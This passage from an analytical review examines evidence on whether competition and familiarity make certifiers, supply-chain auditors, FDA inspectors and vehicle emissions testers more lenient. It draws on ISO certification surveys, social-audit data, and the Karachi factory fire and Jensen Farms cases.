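If leniency wins business, it should affect how firms choose and leave certifiers. Most of the survey evidence comes from Australia and New Zealand, whose shared accreditation body, JAS-ANZ, has supported several studies. The fullest account of switching is Castka (2013), in *Audit and Certification*. It draws on 725 responses from certified firms, with response rates of 17% to 22% across groups.

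On average, holders of ISO 9001 certificates said their certifier's reputation in the industry influenced their choice most, and a competitive price mattered less. Firms with ISO 14001 certificates, on average, gave similar weight to reputation and to having several certificates audited together. But clients of one of the seven largest certifiers rated price 3.52 on a five-point scale and reputation only 3.26. They were as satisfied with their auditors as other certifiers' clients were, but high satisfaction doesn't show that the audits were good, because a firm that wanted an easy pass and got one would be satisfied too. This weakens Castka's conclusion that consistently high satisfaction across certifiers is a sign that the system of oversight is sound.

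About a fifth of the firms had changed certifier at least once. Among switchers with ISO 9001 certificates, 70% of those in New Zealand said another certifier had offered more valuable services, while about 55% of those in Australia said their old certifier had been difficult to deal with. Firms could give more than one reason. For ISO 14001, the most common reason was that senior managers had decided to use one certifier for all their sites, followed by better services and a better price. A few firms had followed an auditor who moved to a new employer.

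Castka does not discuss leniency as a reason. "Difficult to deal with" might mean "too strict", but it could equally mean "unresponsive". The percentages also rest on few firms. A fifth of the ISO 9001 sample is about 55 firms in Australia and 47 in New Zealand, so each figure could easily be off by 13 percentage points.

In *Understanding Firms' Selection of their ISO 9000 Third-party Certifiers*, Castka, Prajogo and colleagues (2015) compared 539 firms certified to ISO 9000. Firms that wanted audits to help them improve, and not just to confirm compliance, tended to choose reputable certifiers. Those certifiers gave more insightful audits, which made clients more satisfied, while saving money on certification made clients less satisfied. This suggests that firms choose certifiers according to what they want from an audit. The study doesn't show how many firms want only the certificate,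 and those firms are the most likely to value a low price or an easy audit.

A third survey, Monash University's *Selection, experience and satisfaction with ISO 9001 certification body and auditors*, bears most directly on strictness. It went to 5,000 firms, and 596 replied. Firms mostly sought certification for external reasons, such as customers' requirements, and chose certifiers on reputation and recommendations from other firms. Of the certifier characteristics examined, service quality and strict auditing had the strongest links to the benefits that firms reported. This suggests that at least some buyers gain from a strict certifier and know it. However, firms that take quality seriously may both choose strict certifiers and get more out of any certificate, and the 88% of firms that did not reply may care less about quality.

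Buyers in these surveys said they mainly wanted competence and good service, with price a secondary concern that mattered more when they switched certifier. Their answers are weak evidence on leniency, because the questionnaires in Castka's study went to the managers responsible for quality or environmental systems, and few such managers would write down that they had changed certifier to avoid a major nonconformity. Many respondents also wanted the auditor to suggest solutions as well as point out problems, although ISO's rules forbid certifiers to act as consultants to the firms they audit. This demand could also lead to leniency, because an auditor who has advised a client on how to fix a problem will find it awkward to report next year that the fix was inadequate.

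A better test would use records of what certifiers did instead of what clients say. Researchers with access to the audit reports of firms that changed certifier could compare audit days and the number and grading of nonconformities before and after the move, using similar firms that stayed as a comparison group. If audit days and nonconformities regularly fell after a transfer, and fell most for firms with serious findings on their record, that would be strong evidence of opinion shopping. At present, accreditation bodies are required to collect only the number of transfers each certifier accepts. The IAF suggests that they look into any sudden rise at the next assessment.

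## How much does an ISO certificate say about what a firm does?

In an ordinary year, an auditor spends about a day and a half at the workshop that makes pump fittings, but the pump manufacturer depends on what happens there on the other 250 or so working days. A firm can write down its routines, get the certificate and then ignore most of them until shortly before the next visit. Researchers call this symbolic implementation, as opposed to substantive implementation, in which people work by the routines. Widespread symbolic implementation would make certificates less useful to buyers, but it would not prove that certifiers are lenient, because a firm can fool an honest auditor.

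### Symbolic implementation

Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that facilities with ISO 14001 certificates did not, overall, have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Facilities that had implemented the standard well did outperform uncertified facilities, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes the poor implementers as firms that had not put much time or money into maintaining and updating their systems. Such differences seem to be common, since a survey of all American holders of ISO 14001 certificates, reported in *Why do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, also found that implementation varied greatly between facilities.

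When some firms implement a standard seriously and others only symbolically, the average effect of certification is hard to detect. If a third of certified facilities run their systems seriously and pollute 15% less as a result, while the rest change nothing, certified facilities as a group pollute only 5% less than they would have done, which a study of moderate size could easily miss. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared 66 Swedish manufacturers that had an environmental management system with 50 that did not, over 12 years, and allowed for improvements made before adoption. It found no statistically significant difference in at least some of the six environmental areas it covered. But a simple comparison of groups this size would miss a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation about three times in four.

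There is also evidence that certification works for some firms. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016), in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, studied toxic releases from American factories that make transport equipment. They estimated the effect of certification separately for light and heavy polluters, using a method meant to account for firms choosing whether to certify. Certification significantly reduced releases among the heaviest 10% of polluters. If the heaviest polluters have the most to gain from a management system, an average over all firms would hide much of the benefit.

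The poor implementers in Aravind and Christmann's study kept their certificates, but their auditors weren't necessarily lenient. ISO 14001 requires a firm to set measurable objectives and run procedures for meeting them, but the firm chooses the objectives, so a facility with modest objectives and a thinly staffed system may still conform. Implementation quality also varies by degree, so any sample will contain a weaker group, even if every facility in it deserves its certificate.

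### How auditors defend their independence

In *Faking ISO 9001 in China* (2019), Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral call the ISO 9001 certificate an "organizational degree", an idea Boiral proposed in 2011. Firms get certified mainly because of commercial and institutional pressure, and they show the certificate to customers much as graduates show diplomas to employers. A degree can lose its meaning because the college sells diplomas, but this can also happen through no fault of the examiner, when students cram for the exam and then forget everything.

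Auditors themselves mostly deny that the client's money affects their verdicts. Dogui, Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2014), in *Audit fees and auditor independence*, interviewed 36 people involved in ISO 14001 certification in Canada. They included 15 auditors, six managers of certifiers, nine consultants, three managers from certified firms and three assessors from the Standards Council of Canada, the national accreditation body. About 75% considered it normal for the client to pay. About 55%, including all 15 auditors, said that it did not harm independence. They gave several reasons:

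- Auditors do not negotiate fees, and their pay does not generally rise with the value of the contract. This does separate the auditor from the sale. But eight of the 15 auditors were freelancers, who presumably need the certifier to hire them again, and the certifier needs the client.
- The client pays for the audit and owes the fee whatever the verdict. The renewal fees are still at risk.
- The Standards Council enforces rules on ethics and can discipline those who break them. The strength of this argument depends on how often accreditation bodies notice leniency.
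- Clients want a thorough audit because it helps them improve. This fits the surveys from Australia and New Zealand, but it holds only for firms that want more than the certificate.

About a quarter of interviewees thought that payment by the client could threaten independence, though they gave very few examples. One freelance auditor estimated that in 30% of cases certifiers stretched the limits of what is acceptable to keep a client. A manager at a certified firm said certifiers became friendlier when they saw that a client wanted to switch certifiers. Two of the Standards Council assessors conceded that auditors could become complacent but said this was very rare.

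The quarter who admitted a problem may be closer to the truth than the majority, since admitting it goes against their interest. But the 30% is one person's guess, and it does not distinguish generous readings of a vague standard from plainly undeserved certificates. The auditors' unanimous denial is also weak evidence that their conflict of interest is harmless. Dogui and colleagues suggest that it may reflect what other researchers have called "moral seduction", in which professionals sincerely persuade themselves that a conflict of interest does not affect them.

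Two thirds of the auditors asked said that the rigour of an audit depended partly on the client's size and resources, and that small firms got the easier audits. At least two described their requirements for small firms as rather minimal. One said he sometimes held back suggestions from firms that could not afford to act on them, and two lead auditors said they sometimes went over small businesses faster. Based on research on financial audits, the interviewers had expected large clients to press auditors for favourable treatment, and about a third of respondents did see such a risk.

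It is reasonable to spend less time auditing a small firm because there is less to audit, and the rules on audit time allow for that. Expecting less compliance from a small firm is harder to justify, because the certificate does not show that the auditor made allowances. A small plating shop can pollute more than a large assembly plant, but customers of both see the same certificate.

Firms also have some control over who audits them. Dogui and Boiral (2013), in *Permanence de l'auditeur et indépendance de l'audit ISO 14 001*, found no formal rules on rotating auditors, so the client's wishes largely decided how long an auditor stayed. That article also uses 36 interviews in Canada, apparently the same ones as the study above, so the two are better treated as one body of evidence. *ISO auditing and the construction of trust in auditor independence* (Kouakou, Boiral and Gendron, 2013) examines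 how auditors, consultants and managers of certified firms come to trust or doubt auditors' independence.

Only three respondents, a consultant and two managers from certified firms, proposed that an intermediary should pay certifiers or assign them to firms. Most of the others expected this to bring more bureaucracy, higher costs and a false sense of security. These objections are fair, but they came largely from people whose income depends on the present system.

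### Three kinds of empty certificate

A certification mill issues certificates or audit reports with little or no real examination. The term covers unaccredited sellers and accredited certifiers that barely examine the firms they certify, and people often use it loosely for forgers too. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral describe all three, drawing on interviews held between September 2014 and January 2016 with 40 quality managers, consultants and auditors who worked in China or with Chinese suppliers.

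Some certificates are forged by copying a genuine one and changing the company's name. These forgeries are not evidence of lenient assessment, because no assessor was involved. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has published notices about unauthorised use of its name and symbol, and Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral report that its cases of fake certificates came from countries including China, Ecuador, Italy, Sweden and the United States. They also cite a 2012 news report from Kenya that a city hall's ISO award was a fake. About 70% of the interviewees thought that forgeries were not the most common kind of fake certificate in China, because a real but undeserved certificate was so easy to get.

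One interviewee described a typical seller of unaccredited certificates as "a man with a printer" who certifies anyone willing to pay, often without an audit. He claims to be accredited by an independent body, but he owns that body himself. Another interviewee said that local consultants sell the advice, the certificate and the accreditation behind it together. But accreditation is voluntary, as two of the consultants interviewed pointed out, and an unaccredited body can carry out a careful audit.

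Some accredited bodies issue certificates after barely examining the firm. The firm produces a generic quality handbook and some copied procedures, and the certifier approves them. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral think this is probably the most widespread kind of certification fraud in China. One interviewee had been offered a certificate for about €6,000. That seems a lot for a superficial audit, so the buyer is presumably paying to avoid the work of running a quality system.

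The most concrete case in the interviews comes from a consultant who sat on the advisory board of a certifier headquartered in the United States. Within a few weeks of opening, the certifier's new office in China submitted about 700 certificates for approval. The head office realised that they were fake, closed the Chinese office and reported it. The consultant's account doesn't say clearly whether the office held Chinese accreditation. Even at two audit days each, the table time for a firm of six to ten people, 700 initial audits would keep 47 auditors busy for six weeks. Anyone who compared the number of certificates with the number of auditors could have seen that the audits had not happened. Another interviewee said that nobody knows how many certifiers would have kept the money.

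These interviews took place before CertSearch, the database of accredited certificates, existed, and several interviewees complained that there was no central register. A buyer who uses CertSearch now has a reasonable chance of spotting a forgery or a certificate from an unaccredited body. It doesn't protect buyers against an accredited certifier that barely examines its clients, because the certifier's accreditation is genuine and its certificates are valid.

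How common empty certificates are in China remains uncertain, and neither an interview study nor a survey gives a usable estimate. In the interviews, a supply-chain auditor who worked for American clients said half the certificates he saw were fake, and a consultant put the share that broke the international rules at 75%. These figures measure different things, and both come from people hired partly because their clients distrust certificates. The interviewers also found many subjects through recommendations from earlier ones, which tends to bring in people with similar views. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral cite a 2015 UNIDO report in which 75% of nearly 7,000 company representatives rated the credibility of certifiers in China as good or very good. But China's accreditation body had promoted that report, and company representatives have little reason to disparage their own certificates.

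### Which findings point to lenient auditors

An honest audit can miss a lot. The firm knows the date of the visit, the auditor has a day or two, and much of the evidence is on paper. Suppose a workshop fills in its inspection records only in the month before the audit. An auditor who picks ten records at random from the past year will almost certainly notice the gap. But if someone fills in the missing eleven months the night before, all ten will look fine, and a careful, honest auditor may pass the workshop.

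Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral describe another type of fake certificate, in which a consultant writes a full quality system for the firm, nobody uses it, and staff produce records for each audit. Their interviewees thought this was common, perhaps worldwide. If the auditor was deceived, the certificate is not evidence of leniency. But sometimes the company that wrote the system also audited it, so the auditor could hardly have been deceived. ISO's rules forbid this combination, and interviewees described it as a way for certifiers to be flexible.

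Fast certification is also ambiguous evidence. Firms normally take 12 to 18 months to implement ISO 9001 and get a certificate. In the UNIDO report, about 7% of firms in China took less than three months, and the share was close to 12% among those certified in the previous three years. An auditor who arrives that early has few records to examine, and the report recommended that certifiers pay special attention to such firms. But some of them may already have had good routines and only needed to document them.

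Other findings are hard to reconcile with honest audits, even brief ones. About 70% of the interviewees in the study of China said that certifiers might do surveillance or renewal audits without visiting the firm. They were describing auditors who only did paperwork, although some audits done without a visit today might be remote audits. One consultant often found that staff at factories with certificates from dubious certifiers knew very little about their own quality documents. Ordinary audits include staff interviews, so a certifier that had examined those factories properly should have noticed. The Canadian auditors who expected less of small firms also knew what they were overlooking.

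These findings support the claim that certifiers are lenient, but they are much weaker evidence that leniency wins business. For example, a certifier trying to keep its valuable clients would have little reason to go easier on small firms, which bring in little money. Sympathy or a shortage of time would explain it. A certifier might also worry that a small firm would give up its certificate altogether if the audit became too demanding, which could happen even in a market without competition.

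The interviews in China contain one account of clients moving to an easier assessor, though it concerns product certificates from the Canadian Standards Association, not ISO 9001. According to the interviewee, manufacturers in China used to buy these certificates from a laboratory for about a thousand euros. The association's managers grew tired of this and imposed stricter requirements in China than elsewhere. Chinese manufacturers then began to apply in the United States, where certificates had become easier to get. This is only one person's story, but it describes opinion shopping between offices of the same certifier.

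## Do supply-chain auditors report less when they know or depend on the factory?

ISO certifiers publish almost nothing about what their auditors find. More is known about social audits, in which private firms check whether a factory or farm complies with labour law and with its customers' rules on working conditions. One large auditing firm gave researchers its records of nearly 17,000 of these audits, which show who visited each factory, who paid, and how many violations the auditors reported.

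### How a social audit works

Most large brands buy their clothes, shoes and toys from factories they do not own. They give these suppliers a code of conduct, a contractual list of requirements on matters such as working hours, pay, child labour and fire exits. They then hire an auditing firm to check compliance. The auditors look round the site, read payroll records and talk to managers and workers. The auditing industry's own estimate of its value is more than $300 million, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025), an advocacy report which criticises the audits as inadequate.

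Unlike an unannounced audit, an announced one gives the factory several weeks to fix problems or hide them.

Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes it passes the bill to the factory or to the agent who arranged the order. Even when the factory pays, the brand usually decides which factories need an audit, so the factory may have little say in who audits it. Under ISO 9001, by contrast, the company seeking certification both chooses and pays its certifier.

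Some factories do seek certificates for themselves. The best known is for SA8000, a standard on working conditions created by Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York non-profit. One interviewee in Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits Not People* (2020) described the certificate as a feather in a factory manager's cap, and it came close to guaranteeing orders.

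### What one firm's auditors recorded

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. About 70% of the audits were in China, including Hong Kong and Macao, and garment factories were the largest identified group. The auditing firm supplied the data on condition of anonymity.

Short and colleagues measured the number of violations that auditors recorded, which averaged 6.5 per audit. They counted only violations of rules that the firm said its auditors interpreted the same way everywhere, such as those on child and forced labour, working hours, minimum wages, discipline, and health and safety. They left out the right to organise, among other subjects, because its interpretation varied between countries.

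They used a regression to estimate how each feature of an audit affected the count while the others stayed fixed. The controls included the number and average age of the auditors, whether the visit was announced, the year, the buyer's home country, and the income, regulation and press freedom of the factory's country. Their main estimates were:

| Feature of the audit | Change in recorded violations | Number per audit |
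|---|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | −4% | −0.3 |
| The supplier or an agent paid, not the buyer | −8% | −0.6 |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | about +5% | +0.35 |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | +7% | +0.4 |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | +2% | +0.14 |
| Longest-serving member had six years at the firm, not two | +9% | +0.6 |

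Violations rose with experience, but by less with each year, and levelled off at about six years. A postgraduate degree made no detectable difference.

Short and colleagues suggest that female auditors may follow the rulebook more closely, and that workers in these factories, who are mostly women, may speak more freely to them. The auditors all worked for the same firm and checked the same rules, but their sex affected the number of violations reported nearly as much as who paid for the audit. Some of the difference between audit results is therefore unrelated to payment.

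The payment estimate is fairly solid. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 13% fewer violations, and it stayed statistically significant in all four subsamples that Short and colleagues tried. The estimate for returning auditors is much less solid, with an interval from 0.4% to 8%. It dropped to about 3%, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, when they included only teams of two or more, and again when they excluded each factory's first audit. I would give the most weight to the test without first audits, because no first audit in the sample could have had a returning auditor. The training estimate also lost significance in those two subsamples.

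### Did the factory improve?

A returning auditor who records fewer violations may have become lenient, but the factory may also have fixed what the auditor found last time. The average fell from 9.1 violations at a factory's first audit to 6.6 at its second and 5.0 at its fourth. Returning auditors never conduct a first audit, so in a simple comparison with new auditors, much of this drop would appear to be an effect of the auditor's return.

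To deal with this, Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time, so that permanent differences between factories would not affect the result. They also allowed for how many audits the factory had already had and whether the visit was a re-audit, which usually covers only the areas where an earlier audit found violations. In effect, they compared a second audit by a familiar auditor with a second audit by a new one.

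Correlations in the paper's appendix imply that, before adjustment, audits with a returning auditor recorded about two fewer violations than other audits. After adjustment the gap was 0.3 violations, so something other than familiarity explained most of the original gap.

Auditors recorded slightly more violations in the raw data when the supplier or agent paid than when the buyer paid, but the adjustment reversed this result. Suppliers and agents paid more often in poorer countries with less press freedom, where factories tended to have more violations. Comparing audits of the same factory removes much of this difference between factories, but the estimate then depends on the factories where the payer changed between audits. If brands had started charging factories after the factories improved, the 8% difference would partly reflect real improvement. According to the researchers' interviews,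 brands did not base the decision on a factory's violations or rate of improvement.

The auditing firm also said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. The researchers checked for bias in how the firm assigned trained and experienced auditors and found none, but the check did not cover returning auditors or payment.

A factory could also learn what a particular auditor looks for and fix only that. The number of reported violations would then fall without the factory becoming much better or the auditor becoming lenient. The study cannot rule this out because nobody went back to the factories to count the actual violations.

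### Inspectors with no client to please

Government inspectors offer a cleaner test of familiarity, because the plants they visit neither choose nor pay them. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied whether medical device plants inspected by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2006 later had to recall products. Their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls.

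The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, although only 171 of the inspections were third visits. A clean result on a first visit predicted fewer recalls, but clean results became unreliable as the investigator got to know the plant. In one version of the model, about two further visits by the same investigator erased the difference in recall risk between plants with the best and worst results.

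Measuring recalls avoids the main weakness of counting violations. If returning investigators found less because plants had improved, recalls should have fallen. Ball argued in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are also hard to manipulate. But firms can still influence them, because they issue nearly all recalls voluntarily, according to The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*.

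Recalls might also rise because an investigator who knows the plant well spots defects that a newcomer would miss. But that would not explain why a clean result from a familiar investigator predicted so little, since an investigator who reports nothing has presumably not pressed for a recall.

According to the online appendix by Ball and colleagues, returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to give the worst result, which calls for official action. The harm therefore did not take the form of softer verdicts, at least among the most severe ones. Siemsen suggested instead that familiarity lets the plant relax its standards. Ball's explanation was that investigators become complacent.

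Recall risk rose when the same investigator made consecutive visits, as happened in 73% of repeat inspections. It was about 40% lower when an investigator returned after someone else had inspected the plant in between. That difference is surprisingly large and is based on only 423 visits, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

Ball and colleagues recommend rotating investigators. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) says this could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, which may be optimistic. Only a third of the inspections were repeat visits, and if these had been spread evenly across plants, the estimates would imply a reduction of around 10%. The 20% figure would be right only if repeat visits were concentrated at plants with many recalls, and the correlations in the appendix show that they were to some extent.

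The familiarity effect can therefore arise without any commercial motive. This makes the small estimate for social auditors more believable, though it is statistically fragile. It also means that a drop in findings under a familiar auditor is not always a favour to the client.

### What factories hide

Auditors can record only what they detect, and factories often mislead them. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour relations scholar at Cornell University, led research on 40,458 factory audits over seven years. About 45% relied on falsified or unreliable information, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. The share was above half for the 31,652 audits in China and India, so it can hardly have been much more than a quarter elsewhere.

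The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. Factories gain most from falsifying these records, because a brand that sees a 75-hour week may take its orders elsewhere. In one case, the same auditing firm audited the same supplier more than once in the same period and reached very different conclusions.

This is evidence that factories deceive auditors, not that auditors are lenient, except where an auditor suspects that the payroll is false and accepts it anyway. AsiaGlobal Online reports that auditors have limited power to investigate suspicious claims, that the factory often pays them, and that auditors and brands seldom face legal consequences for inaccurate reports. An auditor therefore has little reason to challenge records he doubts, whether or not he fears losing the client.

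Short and colleagues found that unannounced audits, which should make deception harder, recorded only 0.2 more violations than announced ones in the full sample, a difference that could easily be chance. When they left out each factory's first audit, unannounced audits recorded about 8% more violations, which was statistically significant. Factories that have already been audited may know better what to tidy up before an announced visit.

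### Two audits before a disaster

On 20 August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA issued an SA8000 certificate to Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi that made jeans for export. The factory burned on 11 September. Nearly 300 people died according to early reports, and more than 250 according to later ones. The dates come from a joint statement by SAI and its accreditation agency, SAAS, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*.

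*Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that two inspectors had visited the factory and that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety. Many of the victims died behind locked exits, and there were bars on windows. Barred windows are harder to hide from an auditor than locked exits, which a factory can unlock for the day of the audit.

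Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire* (2012) notes that RINA held accreditation from SAAS. A buyer's statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* says that an independent third party also audited the factory four times for the buyer, and that no fire-safety findings remained after the last audit in December 2011. The buyer was defending itself, but if its statement is accurate, a certifier's wish to please the factory cannot be the whole explanation for the missed fire hazards.

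Six years after the fire, a group of campaign organisations complained about RINA under the OECD's procedure for multinational companies. RINA defended its actions (Just Style, 2018). After mediation, it refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the victims' families, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. So even after a catastrophe, a certifier may face consequences for a bad certificate only years later, if at all.

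More is known about Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, because congressional staff interviewed most of those involved. On 25 July 2011 an auditor spent about four hours at its packing facility and scored it 96%, a "superior" rating. That summer its cantaloupes infected 146 people with listeria, a bacterium, and 30 of them died. When the FDA visited on 10 September, 13 of the 39 samples it took contained listeria, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012).

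The auditor noted one of the probable causes on the front page of his report, the lack of antimicrobial solution in the farm's wash water, but he took off no points for it. A subcontractor of Primus Labs, one of the largest food-safety auditors in the United States, had sent him. The subcontractor's president, Jerry Walzel, told the committee's staff that auditors deducted points only for breaches of FDA regulations, and the FDA had issued only guidance on washing melons. The auditor may have scored the farm correctly by Primus's rules. Those rules were undemanding, and 97.5% to 98.7% of Primus's audits in 2008–2010 ended in a pass.

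This auditor had not audited the farm before, so familiarity does not explain the score. Walzel had audited it in 2010 and given it 95%, and had also worked for it as a consultant. The Jensen brothers said he advised them after that audit to replace their cooling equipment. They bought second-hand potato-processing machinery, which was another probable cause of the outbreak. Walzel said he could not remember whether he had given any advice.

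### How much of this concerns competition?

The FDA's investigators had no competitors and did not depend on clients, so Ball and colleagues' results are only about familiarity. Short and colleagues used data from a single auditing firm, so their results cannot show whether auditors record fewer violations when they have more competitors.

Their payment result seems to depend more on who paid than on who chose the auditor. Factories may have chosen their own auditor in some of the 751 audits that followed a third party's protocol. Excluding those audits reduced the payment effect from 8% to about 6%, a difference well within the margin of error. Factories that paid therefore got better reports even where the brand had probably chosen the auditor. The auditing firm may have wanted the factory's goodwill, or it may have made shorter visits to factories that paid, a possibility that remains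 because the study did not control for audit length. A later section describes an experiment that changed both who chose the auditor and who paid.

Competition could still lead auditors to report less by making them more familiar with the factories. Several managers of auditing firms told the researchers that sending back the same auditor can make an audit quicker and cheaper, because he already knows the site and the staff. A firm under price pressure would therefore have a reason to send familiar auditors, even if it didn't want to be lenient. Rotating individual auditors would cost the firm money, but it is a milder remedy than making clients change auditing firms.

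Of the two disasters, only Jensen Farms offers much of a hint about competition between assessors. A large retailer had supplied a list of about ten acceptable auditors, and the farm chose Primus from it. The committee's staff reported no sign that the farm was looking for an easy pass, and it had little need to, because a pass seems to have satisfied buyers. Executives at its distributor could not recall a buyer asking a grower with a passing grade to fix anything. Under those conditions, an auditor would have gained nothing by being stricter. The president of Primus, Robert Stovicek, told the staff that his company would "be a rogue element" if it held growers to more than the industry's baseline standards.

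## Do vehicle inspectors pass more cars when they have more competitors?

Vehicle inspection is the clearest test of whether assessors become more lenient when they have more rivals, which the factory audits could not show. Many governments require cars to pass regular exhaust or roadworthiness checks, and most American states with emissions programmes license private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test them. The stations in a state apply the same pass-or-fail standard and drivers can go to any of them, but the number of rivals within a few blocks of a station ranges from none to a dozen.

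Researchers also have a better idea of whether a car should pass than whether a management system should. Regulators keep records of millions of tests, often with the car's make, model, age and mileage, which account for most of the legitimate reasons one car fails more often than another. A car that fails its first test counts as a failure, whereas an ISO certifier normally lets a firm correct the problem before deciding whether to certify it.

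### Do drivers reward a lenient station?

In *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, Hubbard (1998) found that California inspectors generally helped cars pass the emissions test, even though a garage that both tests and repairs cars could make money by failing sound ones. Drivers there need an emissions certificate every two years. Inspectors could help by warming up the engine before the test or by being lenient in the visual check of the emission controls.

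State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no consequences for the driver. According to the summary in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001), inspectors at private stations cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. Part of that gap may exist because drivers can have their engines tuned before a planned test. But recent models were no less likely to fail at new-car dealers when a warranty covered the repairs. This suggests that inspectors had a motive for passing cars, because honest mistakes would not depend on who pays for the repair, and a failure under warranty cost the driver little and brought the dealer paid work.

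Inspectors at chain stores such as Sears were much more likely to fail a given type of car than inspectors at independent garages or petrol stations, and stations with many inspectors failed more cars than those with few. Hubbard's explanation is that a mechanic in a large shop gains little personally when a driver comes back.

Hubbard tested whether drivers do come back by following cars at 29 neighbouring stations in Fresno, California, from one test in 1990 to the next in 1992. Among cars that had passed, 72% returned to the same station, compared with 56% of those that had failed. Both figures leave out drivers who went elsewhere in the city, so the true rates are lower. After adjusting for prices and other features of the stations, Hubbard estimated that failing a car put its driver off returning as much as adding $22 to the price of the next test. The average driver paid about $29 for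 a test.

A driver whose car has failed might also switch stations because he now knows the car is in poor condition and wants a different kind of garage. If so, drivers who left after a failure should have chosen different stations from those who left after a pass. Hubbard found no sign of this.

Drivers also seemed to know which stations were lenient, although the regulator did not publish failure rates. Hubbard estimated that one extra failure a month would eventually cost a station about $98 a month in test revenue and $47 in profit. These figures are less certain than those on returning drivers because they come from comparing only 29 stations. When Hubbard tried to account for stations choosing their prices and strictness together, the estimates became too imprecise to confirm or contradict the first ones.

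Hubbard's results are good evidence that leniency keeps clients. They don't show that a station becomes more lenient when it has more rivals, because Hubbard did not compare areas with more and less competition.

### Counting the rivals in New York

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, made that comparison using 28 million emissions tests done at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. For each station, they counted the other stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks). Almost half of the stations had none. The average test took place at a station with 1.6 such rivals.

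The test reads the car's computer. A car fails if its engine warning light is on, or if too many of its "readiness indicators" are unset, meaning that the computer has not yet checked parts of the emission system. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes, which turns off the light but also resets the indicators until the car has been driven a lot more. He can also plug the testing machine into a clean car of the same model.

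After adjustment for the car, the year and the area, each extra rival raised the chance of a pass by 0.089 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.14). The average pass rate was 93%, so one more rival turned about one failure in 80 into a pass. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have been failures over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is about 2% of the failures recorded.

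The New York effect is small compared with the halving of the failure rate in California, but the two figures measure different things. Hubbard's California figure includes leniency from any cause, while the New York figure includes only the part that varies with the number of stations within two blocks. A station with no rival that close may have several a mile away. The first rival raised pass rates about three times as much as the average rival did, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

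Competition seems to have worked mainly by reducing the share of strict stations. Of the stations with no close rival, 10.9% were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of the others. The difference at the lenient end was smaller and could be due to chance.

### Could the cars simply have been cleaner?

Stations might cluster in areas where drivers look after their cars. To allow for this, Bennett and colleagues compared cars of the same make and model, adjusted for model year and mileage, within areas that share the first three digits of a postcode. They could not observe how well each owner had maintained the car. They therefore looked at whether the effect of an extra rival appeared where cheating was easy or useful, and disappeared elsewhere:

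| Cars or stations | Change in pass rate for each extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | +0.09 |
| Cars of model year 2000 or older | +0.25 |
| Cars of model year 2001 or newer | about 0 |
| Ordinary makes | +0.11 |
| Luxury makes | −0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Fleet stations, closed to the public | −0.82 |

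The comparison by model year is the most convincing evidence. The rules allow cars from 1996 to 2000 two unset indicators but newer cars only one, which makes erasing the codes much less useful. In a University of California experiment that Bennett and colleagues cite, half of the failing cars could pass after a reset if two unset indicators were allowed, but only a quarter if one was. If careful owners explained the higher pass rates where stations had more rivals, newer cars would have passed more often there too. Their pass rate had room to rise, since 2001 models failed more often than 2000 models, but extra rivals had no effect on it.

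Luxury cars are a weaker test of the same idea because their owners were less likely to change station when other stations were nearby, so a station gained less by pleasing them. Extra competitors made no clear difference to luxury cars' results.

Results from the 442 fleet stations are harder to interpret. These stations belong to bodies such as police departments, universities and utilities, and test only their owners' vehicles. They do not compete for customers, so their pass rates should not depend on how many stations are nearby. Bennett and colleagues cite the absence of a rise in fleet pass rates as support for their finding, but the rates fell sharply as the number of nearby stations increased. Something other than competition therefore seems to lower pass rates in areas with many stations, perhaps that city fleets use their vehicles more heavily. If it also lowers pass rates for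 private cars, the true effect of competition is larger than the estimate, but fleet vehicles may not be a good guide to private ones.

Bennett and colleagues say their results are not definitively causal, because stations choose where to open. But the pattern across older, newer and luxury cars is hard to explain unless some stations manipulate tests to please drivers.

### What a failed driver costs, and how newcomers behave

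New York drivers were 11% less likely to return to a station the following year if it had failed their car, and stations with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose these drivers. About 42% of cars returned in a typical year, so the drop was about five percentage points.

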